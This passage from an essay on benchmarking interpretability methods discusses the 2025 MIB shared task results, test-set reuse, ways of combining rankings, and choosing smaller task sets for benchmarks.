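Entrants also make choices, such as which settings to tune and which results to report. A private test set limits these choices because only the organisers can score a method on it. The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition with a private test set on MIB in 2025. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) allowed entrants two submissions a week and let them enter only some of the models and tasks.

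Arad and colleagues count four teams. Three entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one entered two methods in the causal-variable track. The teams were not fully independent of each other or of the benchmark's builders. Eight of the nine people behind the causal-variable entry also worked on one of the circuit entries. Another circuit entry came from a team that included Arad and Belinkov, who co-wrote the paper reporting the competition's results, and at least three of that team's members had helped build MIB. People who built a benchmark know it better than outsiders do, though this doesn't mean that anyone cheated.

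Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combine existing methods in three ways. The parallel version averages the scores that EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG give each connection. The sequential version starts Edge Pruning, a slower method, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. The hybrid version averages all four sets of scores.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, instead improved how a circuit is built from its connections' scores. They dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, reserved part of the circuit for helpful connections, and used an optimiser to choose the rest. The optimiser's circuits had much higher total scores than those built by the usual step-by-step procedure, but were only slightly more faithful.

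The table shows the published private-test scores, averaged over the three model-task pairs that Mondorf and colleagues entered: IOI in GPT-2, IOI in Qwen-2.5, and multiple choice in Qwen-2.5.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (existing method) | 0.027 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid | 0.030 | 1.83 |
| Parallel | 0.037 | 1.59 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.037 | 1.55 |
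| Sequential | 0.040 | 1.75 |

Mondorf and colleagues describe EAP-IG-inputs as the best method overall in MIB's original comparison. It kept its place on CMD but lost it on CPR. Its CMD lead over the hybrid is so small that it could be due to rounding, so the two are best treated as tied on that metric. Arad and colleagues also conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric.

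Their own table makes the entries look better on CMD. It is labelled as private-test results, but its scores for EAP-IG-inputs match the public-test scores that Mondorf and colleagues copied from MIB's original paper, so comparisons in the table between entries and older methods may mix two test sets. By those scores, EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.043, and the hybrid beats it easily. Most of the difference between the two test sets comes from multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.08 on the public cases and 0.05 on the private ones. Each set has only 50 cases.

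Averages also hide the parallel version's weakness on the private multiple-choice cases, where its CPR is 0.79, compared with 1.15 for EAP-IG-inputs. Gains on IOI cancel this loss in the average. Mondorf and colleagues nevertheless describe the parallel version's improvements as consistent.

A private test set can also lose some of its value through repeated use. The competition ran for about 11 weeks, long enough for more than 20 submissions. If a team submitted 20 equally good variants with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would be about 1.9 standard deviations too high on average.

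New cases also can't correct a problem with the test itself. In the causal-variable track, one entry added a simple nonlinear step to DAS and, in Llama-3.1, scored 9 to 12 percentage points above DAS on the three facts about cities. The team's other entry used a more flexible nonlinear network and did about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn a quantity that the model doesn't represent. Private cases wouldn't reveal this, because the score only measures whether the intervention produces the expected answer.

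### Combining rankings

Makers can depend less on any one setting by ranking the methods under many settings and combining the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged ranks, while Duan and colleagues counted how often each method beat each of the others. These approaches can disagree. Suppose three settings rank four methods as follows:

| Setting | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
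| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |

Suppose a benchmark ranks four methods, A to D, in three settings. A beats B in two settings, but B has the better average rank, 1.67 against 2. Without C and D, which lose to B in every setting, A would have the better average, 1.33 against 1.67. The choice of weaker competitors can therefore decide the winner. Counting how many settings each method wins against another avoids this, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

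Combining rankings also multiplies the computation required. If a setting distorts scores in a known way, correcting the metric may be better. The symmetric relevance gain, for example, removes much of the effect of how evaluators fill hidden parts of an image.

A combined score can also hide that two methods suit different uses. Mondorf and colleagues tuned their Edge Pruning step to make CMD minus CPR as low as possible. If both scores come from the same circuits, a circuit with faithfulness $f$ contributes

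$$|1-f| - f = \begin{cases} 1-2f & \text{if } f < 1,\\ -1 & \text{if } f \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

A circuit that matches the full model therefore gets the same score as one with ten times the model's answer margin. Method M from the earlier example, which matches the model at every size, scores 0 − 1 = −1. Method P, which leaves out the components that work against the right answer, scores 0.75 − 1.75 = −1. The two methods tie, although M is better for reproducing the model's behaviour and P is better for getting the strongest push towards the right answer. Benchmark makers can publish a combined ranking as a summary, but users need the separate scores to choose a method.

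### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

Every extra setting requires more computation, so benchmark makers may want to use fewer tasks without changing the ranking. Researchers have tested ways to do this on AI agents and other machine-learning models, but not on interpretability methods.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It proposes keeping only tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% among earlier agents. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail can't distinguish between them. If a share $p$ of agents pass, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. On seven of the benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks.

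Ndzomga compared the resulting rankings with those from all the tasks, and did the same for random selections of equal size. These are Spearman correlations for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks of middling difficulty | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| CoreBench Hard | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
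| Online Mind2Web | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The last column exaggerates the rule's advantage, because it gives the worst of hundreds of random draws while the first column gives an average. Still, a benchmark maker who picks tasks at random usually draws only once and could get a bad set. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks of middling difficulty. The rule gave a correlation of 0.74 there, and the worst random draw gave −0.19.

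The rule needs full results from at least five to ten agents first, and Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability can make the selected tasks outdated. For interpretability, another risk is that a new family of methods might solve the tasks on which every existing method fails.

Large random samples are often good enough. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) looked for the smallest accuracy gap at which a reduced benchmark would order two language models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, no selection method reached 80% for models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods. The selected questions also predicted rankings on new questions nearly as well, at least when the team drew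 them from a whole benchmark rather than one subject.

Dropping whole datasets is riskier than dropping questions. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) chose datasets by their features, without looking at model performance. For time-series classifiers, a typical selection procedure needed five of the 112 datasets to reach an average correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking, and 11 for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 0.9 as well. For recommender systems, no procedure met the stricter standard with up to 20 of the 30 datasets, and none clearly preserved the order better than random selection.

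A selection can also preserve the overall order but misidentify the winner. On Gusev and Zaytsev's language tasks, choosing datasets that differed as much as possible gave an average Spearman correlation of about 0.96, compared with 0.93 for random selection. But its mean reciprocal rank, which mainly reflects the top of the ranking, averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random selection.

These studies mostly treat the full benchmark's ranking as correct. A smaller set that reproduces that ranking will also reproduce its biases, such as any that come from having too few cases with no cause. Ndzomga also recommends publishing one file with every agent's result on every task, which would help with this problem. If makers of interpretability benchmarks did the same for every method and case, readers could apply their own inclusion rules to the scored cases.

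### Selection as a statement of purpose

A ranking can depend on what was included without being flawed. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". MIB's criterion is locating the mechanisms behind a task or concept and confirming them by intervention. On this view, a method that can't do that should rank low, even if it would do well on a benchmark with other aims. Averaging over every defensible setting could produce a ranking that isn't useful for any particular purpose.

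This is a good argument for choices that follow from a benchmark's purpose. A team that wants to explain how models add correctly has a reason to leave out wrong sums, and a team studying mistakes has a reason to keep them. The argument doesn't cover choices that makers or entrants make for convenience, such as leaving out a large model because a method needs too much memory. If a ranking reverses because of such a choice, we learn little about what the field should value.

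MIB treats these two kinds of choice differently. It combines results over a range of circuit sizes instead of choosing one, but it keeps CPR and CMD separate because they serve different purposes. The 75% accuracy threshold is harder to classify. It makes sense if the aim is to explain how models succeed, but it also gave Llama-3.1 five of the eleven columns, which no stated purpose requires. Benchmark designers can more convincingly defend a selection as part of their purpose if they stated that purpose before seeing which method won.
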